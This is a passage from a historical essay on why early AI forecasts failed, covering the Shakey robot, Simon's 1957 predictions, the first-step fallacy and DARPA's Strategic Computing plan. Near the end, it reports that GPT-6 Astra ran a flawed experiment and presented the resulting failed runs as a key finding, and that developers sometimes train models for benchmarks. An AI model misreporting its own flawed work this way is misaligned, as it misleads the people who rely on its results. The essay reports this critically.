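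Dobson and Mosteirin write that it is "not exactly clear" who oversold the machine, but according to the description of their book at Open Book Collective, which promotes open-access publishing, the funders, the press and the inventor were all to blame. The documents support the description. Rosenblatt named most of the predicted abilities, his sponsor arranged the demonstration, and reporters left out words such as "ultimately" and "in principle", which had kept his claims defensible.

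### The robot in Life magazine

Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The project began in 1966 with money from the Pentagon's research agency. According to Engadget (2014), the robot bumped into things and made wrong turns as it learned to navigate the laboratory. It had a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors, and a computer in a nearby room planned its movements. It could understand about 100 words of typed English.

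Those last details come from the Life article, which is otherwise a poor guide. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes a scientist typing an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looked into each open room and found the platform in the fourth. Its wheels were too small to climb up. It detected a ramp across the room, pushed it against the platform, nudged it again to close a gap at one corner, drove up and pushed the block off. Darrach wrote that he got gooseflesh when he realized the robot was thinking the same thing he was. He added that, with the right equipment and instructions, it could travel about the moon for months, collecting rocks and laying planks over crevices.

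Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said that Darrach had seen nothing of the kind. The team was switching computer systems during the visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael added that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. On the article's claim about the moon, the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor. Muehlhauser, who gathered Raphael's testimony from histories of the field, also lists some plain errors. The article misspells the robot's name throughout and calls the computing pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

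Raphael's colleague Charles Rosen was more forgiving. He recalled that the article contained a lot of rubbish but described Shakey pretty well, and that the group "got a lot of notoriety from it!" Both memories could be accurate if Darrach wrote up what the scientists told him about the robot as something he had seen. The moon passage may have started in a similar way. The original proposal, which appears in *1967*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, set a long-range goal for 1970 to 1980 of machines that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment". If that is where the idea came from, Darrach made a goal for the coming decade sound as if it only required fitting the right accessories.

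In the article's most famous passage, Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months it would be at genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Taken literally, this put human-level machines between 1973 and 1978. Darrach wrote that he checked the claim with others in the field. By his account, many thought the timetable somewhat wishful and commonly asked for 15 years, but all agreed that such a machine would come.

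Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal soon after the article appeared, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". His signed writings support him to some extent. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he allowed a generation. Both forecasts were optimistic, but the quotation's three to eight years would have been far shorter, and nothing else he is known to have written around 1970 gives a forecast nearly that short.

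Minsky's account of what he did believe is less convincing. In the 1997 interview he said that he had been a realist, and he cited a remark by his fellow pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no source earlier than 1981 in which Minsky endorsed this view, and none earlier than 1977 in which McCarthy said anything similar. By then the field had become much more cautious. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Minsky may have misremembered his later opinion as the one he held in 1970.

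Minsky may also have said something like it at the time. A reporter who heard "four to four hundred years" and kept only the lower figure would have printed a line much like the disputed one. There is no evidence that this happened, but the possibility means that Minsky and Darrach could both have been honest. The quotation is too doubtful to count as one of the field's failed forecasts, though people often use it as one. The "15 years" figure is no better, since its sources are anonymous and most specialists in the 1972 survey were less optimistic.

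One forecast in the article has no such problem, because Darrach made it himself. He wrote that a chess program called Mac Hack, which could already beat some gifted amateurs, would "probably master the masters" in four or five years. In 1973, New Scientist reported from a British conference that a program able to beat an international master was still a long way off.

Like the reporters of 1954, Darrach described the machines' limits. He wrote that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language and had a hard time telling words from noise. He also mentioned that many computer scientists regarded talk of independent machines as "cybernetic hoopla", but he gave readers a reason to ignore their objections when he said that most of them were engineers preoccupied with hardware.

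### Journalists, scientists and their readers

Historians who have studied larger bodies of coverage disagree about who exaggerated more. C. Dianne Martin used opinion polls and an analysis of newspaper content in a 1993 study of what she called the myth of the "awesome thinking machine". She concluded that journalists had misled the public with bad metaphors and inflated technical claims, while computer scientists tried to correct them. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, reply that the scientists deserve more of the blame than this account gives them.

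One study examined Scientific American and New Scientist, two magazines for scientifically educated readers to which AI researchers also contributed. The sample included 1,240 articles from the index of Scientific American and about 600 from New Scientist, covering the period from its first issue in 1956 to 1975. About 100 of the most relevant articles from each magazine were then read closely. Writers in both magazines regularly described computers in words borrowed from brains, children and living things. A 1971 article titled "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" was about a sense of touch. Writers also presented current failures as problems that would soon be solved. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system.

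This is good evidence that exaggeration began before reporters got the story, but weaker evidence of how common it was. Natale and Ballatore chose articles for relevance and looked for recurring themes, so their study gives no rate of exaggerated claims to compare with newspapers. They also found skeptics in both magazines from at least the early 1960s, during the supposed golden age of optimism. They argue that controversy over whether a thinking machine was possible helped the idea by keeping it in the public eye. That is plausible, and the public quarrels between Rosenblatt and Minsky fit it well, but an argument can attract attention without making anyone expect the machine sooner.

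Some journalists were more careful than the people they wrote about. In 1982 the business magazine Fortune opened an article by ranking true machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution and asking whether a breakthrough was near. Muehlhauser regards this as a hook, because the rest of the article is about how hard it was to make even simple programs work. The writer thought computer "thought" would need several breakthroughs and many more years to rise above "the idiot level". The article also quoted Patrick Winston of MIT, who said that researchers had earlier found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money for AI was hard to get. In 1984 the same writer told Fortune's readers that expert systems that routinely outperformed human specialists would be "much rarer than the hoopla suggests".

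These two articles are by one writer, so they do not show that the business press as a whole was sober. But investors could read a good warning in a leading magazine about four years before the boom stopped growing.

The historical evidence on whether coverage changes what people expect mostly concerns the public. According to Martin, a large part of the American public in the 1950s and early 1960s thought of computers as frightening brains, smarter than people and without limits, which is roughly how newspapers described them. The belief weakened in the early 1970s as computers arrived in ordinary workplaces. That timing suggests using a computer did more to shape opinion than reading about one. The newspapers may also have been repeating what their readers already thought rather than creating the belief.

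Neither Martin's study nor Natale and Ballatore's tests whether publicity changed the dates experts gave in their forecasts. Such a test would need forecasts from the same experts before and after a burst of coverage. The closest evidence is I. J. Good's series of guesses, which shows little sign of such an effect.

The anecdotes suggest that publicity irritated experts more than it excited them. Rosenblatt thought the headlines had lost him scientific support. Dobson and Mosteirin, drawing on an early history of AI, recount that Leon Harmon, who had worked on one of the first electronic computers, was still furious years after finding a perceptron displayed beside that machine in the Smithsonian. If publicity affected the forecasts of people like Harmon, it probably made them expect less from neural networks than the evidence justified.

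## Why success on one task was read as progress towards general ability

In the 1950s and 1960s, many experts watched a program do something that takes intelligence when a person does it, and concluded that the rest of intelligence was not far off. The best-known early statement of this reasoning is a speech that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and gave on November 14, 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. The society's journal printed it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

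Operations researchers used mathematics on problems such as factory scheduling, where the goal is a number and a known method will find the answer. Most of an executive's decisions are not like that. Simon and Newell thought computers could now start on the messier problems too, with the help of heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing a result. Their evidence, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length, was a handful of programs. One had learned to tell an O from an A. Another, which they had written with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of theorems. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed music. Simon warned his audience that such examples were "still very few", but on the strength of them, and of the speed of research, he was willing to make four predictions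 for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about the characteristics of programs.

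He added, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had. According to the paper's introduction, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), the way was already open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind".

Simon and Newell made two leaps. The first, from the rudiments of chess to the world championship, assumes that a program can keep improving at one task. The second, from chess, logic and electric motors to everything people think about, assumes that ability at a few tasks brings ability at the others. The second assumption seemed natural because the few tasks were so impressive. Pamela McCorduck, an early historian of AI, recalls in *Allen Newell*, a chapter of *This Could Be Important*, that the first reasoning programs seemed to confirm an old belief that reasoning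 was "the glory of human intelligence". A history she wrote with the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, which Muehlhauser quotes, describes young researchers who were sure that the principles behind great chess also lay behind all intelligent behavior. They expected to isolate these principles in chess and then apply them elsewhere.

*Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, recounts that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans." But when people say that a person can think, they assume many abilities that nobody had tested in the programs.

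### What became of the four predictions

Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov fulfilled the chess prediction thirty years late. The match was not for the world title, but the prediction had included an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing.

The prediction about a theorem is harder to date, because it depends on which theorems count as "important". In October 1996 a program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory ran for eight days and proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem about the algebra of logic. A contributor to *breakthrough in AI*, an online discussion of the result, placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic. The results of 2026 are clearly in mathematics proper. In September OpenAI presented two results on the gaps between primes when it released the model described in its *GPT-6 Astra*,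 and in November an AI-assisted proof appeared of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. So the prediction came true 29 years late if the Robbins proof counts as important, and 59 years late if it doesn't. A very strict reader could still object that a machine may have helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis but did not discover it, since Riemann stated it in 1859.

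After IBM's Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, *Are mathematicians in jeopardy* (2011) jokingly extrapolated from the interval between IBM's breakthroughs to predict that an IBM machine would claim a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on February 22, 2026. The date was only nine months early, but IBM had nothing to do with what happened, and the close date does not make the extrapolation a sound forecasting method.

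In the speech itself, Simon said a competent judge had told him that the ILLIAC computer's music was "aesthetically interesting". His forecast about music was therefore either close to true already or decades away, depending on the critic. In the 1990s David Cope's composing program wrote a piece in the style of Bach that an audience in Oregon mistook for real Bach. But this was a test of imitation, and critics could admire the imitation while giving most of the credit to Bach.

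The prediction that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs depended on what psychologists would adopt, and they were slow. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies had a computer in the 1960s but was still running no simulations of thought on it in 1969. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that in 1965–66 the machine was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of which went on debugging and maintenance. *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Mind Hacks, 2015) describes how Newell was still urging his colleagues in 1973 to build simulations able to perform the tasks they were meant to explain, which suggests that most theories had not yet taken that form. The idea that thinking is a kind of computing spread from the late 1970s, once psychologists had personal computers. But a theory that treats the mind as a computer is not itself a program, so on a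 literal reading the prediction may never have come true.

When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for a citation in 1998, Simon replied that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998). He had a point about the direction of progress, given the events of 1996 and 1997. But his forecast included a ten-year deadline, and without it the forecast would have been about as informative as the remark in Fortune (1958) that a computer might "someday" prove a new theorem.

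When Deep Blue finally beat the world chess champion, it still lacked the rest of intelligence. It could not have played checkers without new programming. This is a worse problem for the reasoning of 1957 than the delay.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon made his most quoted forecast, that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do." People usually quote it alone, but Muehlhauser points out that it appears in the middle of an argument about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever gives up least by doing it.

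Suppose a machine can process invoices ten times as fast as a clerk but dig ditches only twice as fast as a laborer. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them for invoices and leave the digging to people, even though the machines dig faster. Simon expected this sort of division. He thought people would keep their greatest advantage in some kinds of problem solving, in face-to-face services, and in jobs that involve handling rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

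Muehlhauser takes this context as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level machine intelligence. It seems to justify a narrower conclusion. The context refutes the common impression that Simon was predicting a world without jobs for people, but it does not weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do, because comparative advantage leaves people with work even when machines can do all of it. That claim had plainly failed by 1980, though his ranking of jobs by how long people would keep them was rather good.

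### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that success on a simple case is the first step on a continuous path to the full ability. Hubert Dreyfus took up the same complaint in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 critique for the RAND Corporation. If any advance counted as progress toward the goal, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim to be making progress toward the moon. He noticed that work on translation, problem solving and pattern recognition succeeded quickly on easy cases and then brought diminishing returns.

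Danny Hillis, later a well-known computer designer, visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974 and found it growing explosively. He recalled that by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that", and the methods did not seem to work on larger problems.

A small success is weak evidence of further progress unless the observer also knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. For many early AI programs, it grew very fast. Some first steps do lead to larger advances, as the Wright brothers' flight at Kitty Hawk did.

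Chess is the simplest example. Donald Michie, a machine intelligence researcher at Edinburgh, explains the standard method in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). The program looks ahead as many moves as it can and scores each position it reaches. It then works backward, assuming that White always picks the move with the highest score and Black the one with the lowest. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead *d* half-moves (single moves by one player) means scoring about 35 to the power *d* positions.

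| Half-moves ahead | Positions to score | Time at a million positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Because of this combinatorial explosion, a computer a thousand times faster would search only about two half-moves deeper. Programmers found ways to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. In the best case, this roughly doubles the depth for the same effort, but the growth is still exponential. The theorem-proving program behind the predictions of 1957 had the same problem. According to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*, it proved a few simple theorems before its searches "rapidly became far too slow".

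Michie called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher and thought the remedy was knowledge. One of his examples is a checkerboard with two opposite corner squares cut off, leaving 62. The puzzle is to cover these with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. A program that tries arrangements one by one has an enormous number to get through. But opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one black and one white square, so no search is needed to show that the dominoes can't cover the board.

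In his 1973 report, James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. He saw that programs did well mainly where people had built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject. Michie agreed that the combinatorial explosion was the problem, but the two disagreed about whether a general science of intelligence could overcome it. The government sided with Lighthill. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the report ended British support for AI research at all but two universities.

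Over the next quarter century, computer chess developed mostly as Lighthill had expected. Deep Blue coped with the combinatorial explosion by using special chess circuits, which examined about 200 million positions a second, and a scoring method that its designers had tuned for chess. The techniques that made it champion were of little use outside chess, which is largely why it could do nothing else.

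### Grandmasters without knowing it

Even if search had required little computation, the pioneers would have struggled with tasks that nobody thought of as difficult. Michie pointed out that an amateur chess player can appreciate the depth of a grandmaster's game, but nobody is an amateur at finding their way around a room or fitting parts together by hand. "Every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks," he wrote. After a lifetime of unwitting practice, people assume that what feels simple is simple. He recommended robotics research as a quick way to correct that assumption.

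One of Michie's own illustrations is a blind robot in a very simple world with two places, "here" and "there". The robot can pick something up, let go, or move to the other place. At least one thing is here, everything here is red, and the goal is to get a red thing there. To let a computer deduce the plan by formal logic, a programmer has to write down facts that a two-year-old knows, such as that a thing cannot be in both places at once, that whatever the robot holds travels with it, and that things stay where they are when the robot lets go. Michie reported that having to spell out everything an action leaves unchanged made automatic deduction intractable even in this world.

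The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the idea its best-known form in 1988, when he wrote that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Michie had attributed the hidden difficulty to practice, whereas Moravec attributed it to evolution, since seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only very recently. If either is right, how hard people think a task is tells us little about how hard it will be for a machine, and the pioneers had started with the tasks most likely to make them overconfident.

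Some forecasters partly recognized this. In 1962, I. J. Good suggested that the main difficulty might be to match the untrained mind of a small lizard, which cannot play checkers at all. Getting from the lizard to the baby Newton would then be mainly a matter of expense. He had identified the right obstacle 26 years before Moravec's book, but that did not tell him how long it would take to overcome, and he still guessed 1978 as the date.

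In a 2017 essay on mistaken AI predictions, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks explained why observers keep assuming that a machine able to do one task can do many others. He distinguished performance, which is doing a particular task, from competence, the broader ability that people assume must lie behind it. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners assume that this person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether one can eat it. The image-labeling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions.

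Inferring general ability from success on one task is nearly always correct with people. Anyone who can describe a photograph grew up among other people, has handled objects for years, and learned to speak long before learning to write captions. Listeners already have good reason to believe that such a person has many other abilities, and the caption adds very little evidence. A machine can produce the same caption without any of that background, so its caption is poor evidence of other abilities. The inference has limits even among people. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remarked that some brilliant chess players are not otherwise exceptional, which was a reason to doubt that chess was the core of the mind.

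### The critics on trial

Bellman opened his *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* with what he called the Principle of Optimism, his advice for anyone who wants to be honored as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." It was partly a joke, but critics of AI would have benefited from following it. One success disproves a claim that machines will never do something, but nothing can disprove a claim that they will do it someday.

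Dreyfus's 1965 report has held up better than his reputation among AI researchers would suggest. Muehlhauser expected to find it unimpressive but judged its criticisms of the methods of the day "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus argued that people pick out what matters in a situation before they start to reason about it, and use context to resolve ambiguity, and that programs following explicit rules had no equivalent. He was right that this would stop them. AI researchers barely responded to him, and when they did, they often misrepresented him.

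Dreyfus was less reliable about computers in general than about the programs of his day. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer", though Muehlhauser notes that other passages make clear he meant a computer programmed with the rule-based methods of the time. Taken literally, the broader claims are false, since current models run on digital computers and handle ambiguity and context well. In 1965 he observed that no program could play even amateur chess, and two years later he lost to one at MIT. He also stressed that strong players see where to look on the board and do not count out thousands of possibilities. This is true of people, but Deep Blue beat the best human player largely by counting out possibilities.

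Bar-Hillel had made a similar mistake in deciding that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen", and the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have any. Michie was more careful. He borrowed a pair of sentences from Terry Winograd, who had written a program that conversed in English. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. Deciding who "they" are takes knowledge of politics and people, and Michie concluded that only systems with a great deal of stored knowledge would translate properly. Current models get both sentences right, but their knowledge came from training on huge amounts of text, whereas Michie's contemporaries were trying to write it in by hand.

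The critics were usually right about the programs they examined but went wrong when they extended their verdict to every possible machine. They drew overly pessimistic conclusions from particular programs, which was much the same error as the overly optimistic generalizations they were attacking.

### Models trained on many tasks

The systems of 1957 were separate programs, so one program's success at logic was almost no evidence of how well another laboratory's program played checkers. Developers now train a single model on text, code, images and many kinds of exercises, and the same model that labels Brooks's photograph can also tell a user how far a Frisbee flies. Its abilities are correlated to some extent, as people's are, so it is reasonable to infer more from one success than anyone should have inferred from Simon and Newell's. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines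 AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He calls it jagged because it is still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

Researchers can measure how far success on benchmarks carries over to other work. The research group Epoch AI maintains an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and in November 2026 Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave both models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two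 Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

The 17-point gap deserves some caution. The October version of the test, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, had only 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would and attempted each task once, without help. A few tasks at one small organization cannot settle which model is better at work in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own benchmark of 206 professional tasks but finds it bad at software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a similar profile for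 that model's predecessor, with a record score in mathematics and a software score three points behind a rival's. Two models can evidently reach the same overall score with quite different strengths, so the score alone is not enough to tell which of them will do a given job well.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) suggests that benchmarks overstate models' abilities because test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the tests. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Each step of that work might pass a coding test, but an employee would have been expected to notice that something was wrong with the setup.

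Reading a score of 65 percent as two-thirds of the way to automation would be an example of the first-step fallacy. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may simply have satisfied the easier items on the grading list, and a supervisor would have rejected or revised every one of the results. Still, there is some evidence of continuing progress towards automation. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Hong and colleagues expect other tasks to follow, and they can check by giving the same work to each new model. Simon could not do this with his examples, the letters O and A and a fair game of checkers.

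## How promises made to funders became deadlines

In a 1957 banquet speech, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but the prediction did not commit him to building one. When a researcher predicts a capability to win a grant, the sponsor will expect to see the result, often by a particular date.

The sociology of expectations studies predictions of this kind. Nerlich (2017) explains that a picture of the future can persuade people to invest, and their money then helps bring that future about. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements, and he and his colleague Arie Rip called this the promise–requirement cycle.

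### From promise to requirement

The attempt to transplant pig organs into people is a good example of the cycle. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) reports interviews about it with researchers, surgeons, regulators and a patients' representative, conducted after most of the excitement had passed.

The cycle begins when someone makes a promise. In the early 1990s, new techniques let researchers give pig tissue some of the genetic markers of the human immune system, and supporters began to say that patients might soon receive pig hearts. Other people then accept the promise, often for reasons of their own. One researcher recalled that a large drug company was interested partly because transplants would create a market for drugs that suppress the immune system. Officials then put the promise on their agendas. British regulators appointed a transplant surgeon to the body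 overseeing the field but no neurologists, because they expected transplants of whole organs, not brain cells.

Researchers then turned a vague hope into a specific technical goal, which was to overcome hyperacute rejection, the immune system's immediate attack on foreign tissue. One regulator remembered thinking that after that "it would all be plain sailing". A British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. The goal proved too narrow because there were other immune barriers after the first, but by then investors and patients were relying on it.

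*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) describes innovators, investors, consumers and regulators as bound by mutual obligations, so that anyone who admits to doubts may lose the others' support. Brown cites van Lente's finding that advocates therefore reinforce a promise as its problems become more apparent, until the effort is too great and the promise suddenly collapses. For example, the Swiss drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British pig-organ transplant firm Imutran almost overnight. Late in such a cycle, supporters' public confidence is poor evidence that a technology will work, because they may sound most certain when laboratory researchers are most worried.

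### Who has doubts

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied nuclear missile guidance, noticed that the people who build and test a technology are uncertain about it because they know what can go wrong. Outsiders and competitors are also uncertain, often on moral or commercial grounds. The most confident people are the committed users, who depend on the results without seeing the work behind them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, these users fall in a dip that MacKenzie called the certainty trough, and sponsors usually fall there too.

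Brown and Michael found a similar pattern in their interviews, with two complications. Scientists often raise money for their own work, and the same person can express doubts in the laboratory and certainty to investors. The trough also changes over time. Nearly everyone they interviewed remembered the early 1990s as a more confident time, so a forecaster who asked the people closest to the work back then might still have heard too much optimism.

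They also studied how people use their memories of old predictions. They called recalling past expectations "retrospecting prospects" and using those memories to argue about the future "prospecting retrospects". Their interviewees largely agreed about the past but disagreed about whether stem cells, then the new hope of medicine, would follow the same course. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls". A kidney surgeon thought they would meet fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do".

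People cite the history of AI either to warn that the field is about to disappoint again or to contrast it with methods that now work. The interviews were few, but they illustrate a general problem. Agreeing that earlier forecasts failed does not settle whether the present case is similar, and the people deciding that usually have something to gain from the answer.

### DARPA's plan of 1983

The Strategic Computing Initiative had to promise something Congress would fund. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop computing technology broadly and thought it rather pointless to specify its uses in advance. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was willing to name applications. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes a large part of his success in selling the program to Washington to this willingness.

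DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. These applications were supposed to "pull" the technology. For example, the vehicle would need to see, so researchers would have to improve computer vision, which would require faster computers. DARPA also wanted the applications to test the technology at realistic scale, in case methods that worked in the laboratory failed on larger problems. Its planners therefore knew of the danger Bar-Hillel had called the first-step fallacy.

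DARPA budgeted $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and made later funding depend on progress. It still gave a five-year total, which was about $600 million in the summary and about $500 million in the chapter on management. It estimated this partly by counting the research communities it thought the program would have to create, at a hundred or more people each. That is a reasonable way to plan a research program, but it gives little indication of how hard it is to build a vehicle that can see.

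The technical requirements looked more exact. DARPA calculated that at speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion computer instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional machines managed 30 to 40 million. Navigation would take about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, while existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

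DARPA got these figures by scaling up laboratory experiments, which assumed that the laboratory's methods were right and only needed more computing power. A team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich soon showed that a different method needed far less. By 1989 its vehicle had reached 100 km/h on the autobahn with twelve small computers, according to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, a survey of robot vehicles. Together the computers ran about 120 million instructions a second, roughly 1 percent of DARPA's lower figure. The German system did far less than DARPA wanted. It looked for road edges and a few other features, could not detect obstacles, and was confused by shadows and puddles. But a forecaster who assumed that fast driving on a clear road required DARPA's figure would have predicted it much too late.

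### Twenty percent more

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes how the vehicle's timetable was set. Clinton Kelly, who managed the vehicle program, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers were far too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strenuously, and Kelly compromised on a schedule that he still considered too easy and they still considered too hard.

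This fits MacKenzie's pattern, with the makers doubtful and the sponsor's manager confident, but Kelly also wanted ambitious milestones because he believed pressure would speed up the research. The dates were therefore partly a management tool, and a reader who took them for the experts' best estimate would have been misled. The researchers' original answers were better evidence of what they expected, but the public plan contained only the negotiated dates.

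Companies bidding for the work had their own reasons to promise a lot. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro remembers his team calling him in at the last minute to improve its proposal. The 300-page document moved smoothly from the problem to the company's capabilities and its management plan, but never mentioned a technical approach.

### The vehicle on the road

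Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984, for $10.6 million over 42 months. Late that year DARPA added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that DARPA may have wanted it to coincide with congressional budget hearings. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), written for the company, described the whole project as "driven by" its series of demonstrations.

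| Planned demonstration | Target | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985, smooth road | 1 km at 5 km/h, using vision for at least 75% of the distance | 1 km at an average of 3 km/h in 1985 |
| November 1985, road with sharp corners | 5 km at 10 km/h, using vision throughout | 4 km at 10 km/h in 1986 |
| 1986, road with obstacles | 20 km at 20 km/h | Top speed of 20 km/h in 1987, the year it also avoided obstacles on the road |
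| 1987, open country | 10 km at 5 km/h | Several kilometers at 3.5 to 5 km/h from August 1987, completing about 75% of its runs |

The targets come from Lowrie and colleagues and the results from the National Academies. The vehicle was about a year late on the middle two targets and came fairly close on the others. These errors are small compared with Simon's thirty-year error on chess. Short deadlines helped, and so did starting from the estimates of people who had worked on the problem.

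The deadlines distorted the research more than they distorted the schedule. Martin Marietta had only a few months to prepare, so it could not risk experimental technology and bought most of its components off the shelf. DARPA signed the contracts for the underlying vision research last, although the vehicle was supposed to rely on that research. Some university and company teams received their contracts in August 1985, three months after the first demonstration, and three more waited until well into 1986. Roland and Shiman conclude that the contracting reversed the program's priorities.

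The demonstrations also gave little information about how the vehicle would perform on unfamiliar ground. Engineers chose cross-country routes without obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect, and it could reliably detect only those at least two or three feet high. The National Academies' survey warns against expecting the same speeds in unknown terrain. The vehicle had passed a weak test under favorable conditions, and an army that wanted to send it on reconnaissance needed it to pass a much stronger one.

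Ohlander had worried from the start that the contractor would have no time to try out new software, so he paid for a separate, smaller test vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. He was also curious how much a university could achieve on a far smaller budget. Carnegie Mellon researchers later developed ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer by watching a person drive. It came too late for DARPA's flagship, but in 1991 it drove at more than 80 km/h, the road speed DARPA's plan had aimed to reach by 1990.

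The forecast for road speed was therefore only a year early. The plan relied on rules and much faster computers, but the success came from a descendant of Rosenblatt's perceptron, which most vision researchers had ignored for nearly twenty years. A forecast can be nearly right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong, which makes it harder to learn from old forecasts.

### Japan's ten years

Japan's Fifth Generation project had fewer public tests along the way. In 1981, its planners promised computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and reason from large stores of knowledge. American companies formed a research consortium to keep up. Britain responded by restoring the AI funding it had cut after the Lighthill report, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

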